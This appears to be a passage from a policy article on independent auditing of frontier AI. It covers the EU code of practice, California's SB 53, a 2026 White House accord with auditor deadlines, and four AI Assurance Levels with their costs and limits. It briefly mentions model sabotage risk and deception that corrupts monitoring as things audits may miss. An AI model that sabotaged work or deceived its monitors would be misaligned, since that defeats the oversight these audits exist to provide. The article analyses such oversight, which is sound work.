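Most outside testing is still voluntary, but this is starting to change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a general requirement. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign it must have their models evaluated by independent outsiders, including after release, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is optional, but signatories that comply are presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

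The exception for companies that can't find an assessor could matter a lot. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI.

The code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three Access Levels. On that reading, a company could sometimes meet its duty by letting evaluators query a model but not retrain it or inspect its internals.

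California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer that promises outside testing and then skips it could therefore be fined. The law may also encourage vague promises, since a company that says it "may consider" outside testing can hardly violate that commitment. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such language in existing frameworks, and they say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

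Federal law could change the states' role. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In July, Representative Obernolte proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI with "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether its internal controls were working. A committee of the company's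 board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord set no penalties and originally no dates. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the accord does not require the company behind the External Red Team Alliance to hire an auditor.

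The deadlines followed on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the other deadlines. Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

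This order is awkward because the companies may hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and even a quick audit takes several weeks, so a board committee that meets in January may have no auditor's report to read.

The companies have also agreed to hire their own auditors, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues warn about. Much will depend on who the auditors are, what they may see and whether the public can read their findings. As of 6 December, the published commitments did not settle any of these questions.

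### What an audit involves

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, using information that isn't public. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence such an audit deserves. (The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues are a separate scale.)

| Level | Duration | What auditors can do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
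|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, switch filters off, read some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Also repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
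| AAL-3, high | Several years | Look inside every model and examine any decision or system | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also inspect sites at short notice and use tamper-evident records, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win auditing work if developers followed its advice, but several of its proposals would make that work less comfortable.

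Brundage and colleagues set stricter rules on independence at each level of assurance. For limited assurance (AAL-1), auditors make ordinary disclosures of their conflicts. For moderate assurance (AAL-2), they also need a broader range of clients, publicly disclosed terms, and a waiting period before staff move between the auditor and the developer. For high assurance (AAL-3), the auditor's money can no longer come from the company under audit. This seems about right, because the incentive to please a client matters most when the auditor has to rule out that the client is lying.

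A gift like those in Microsoft's alliance doesn't by itself meet the requirements of any of the four levels, because the recipient has no duty to examine a system and isn't promised access to unreleased versions, internal documents or interviews with staff. The $25,000 is also only 4% to 8% of the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit, and all 18 gifts together might pay for one. The lab that receives the gift may be more independent than a contracted auditor, but independence is only one of the requirements.

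University labs could still contribute to audits. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists for subjects that its own staff don't know well. If an auditor wanted to know how Copilot affects people in abusive relationships, for example, it could hire Tseng's lab. The lab would need a contract, and at AAL-3 Microsoft would not be allowed to pay for it.
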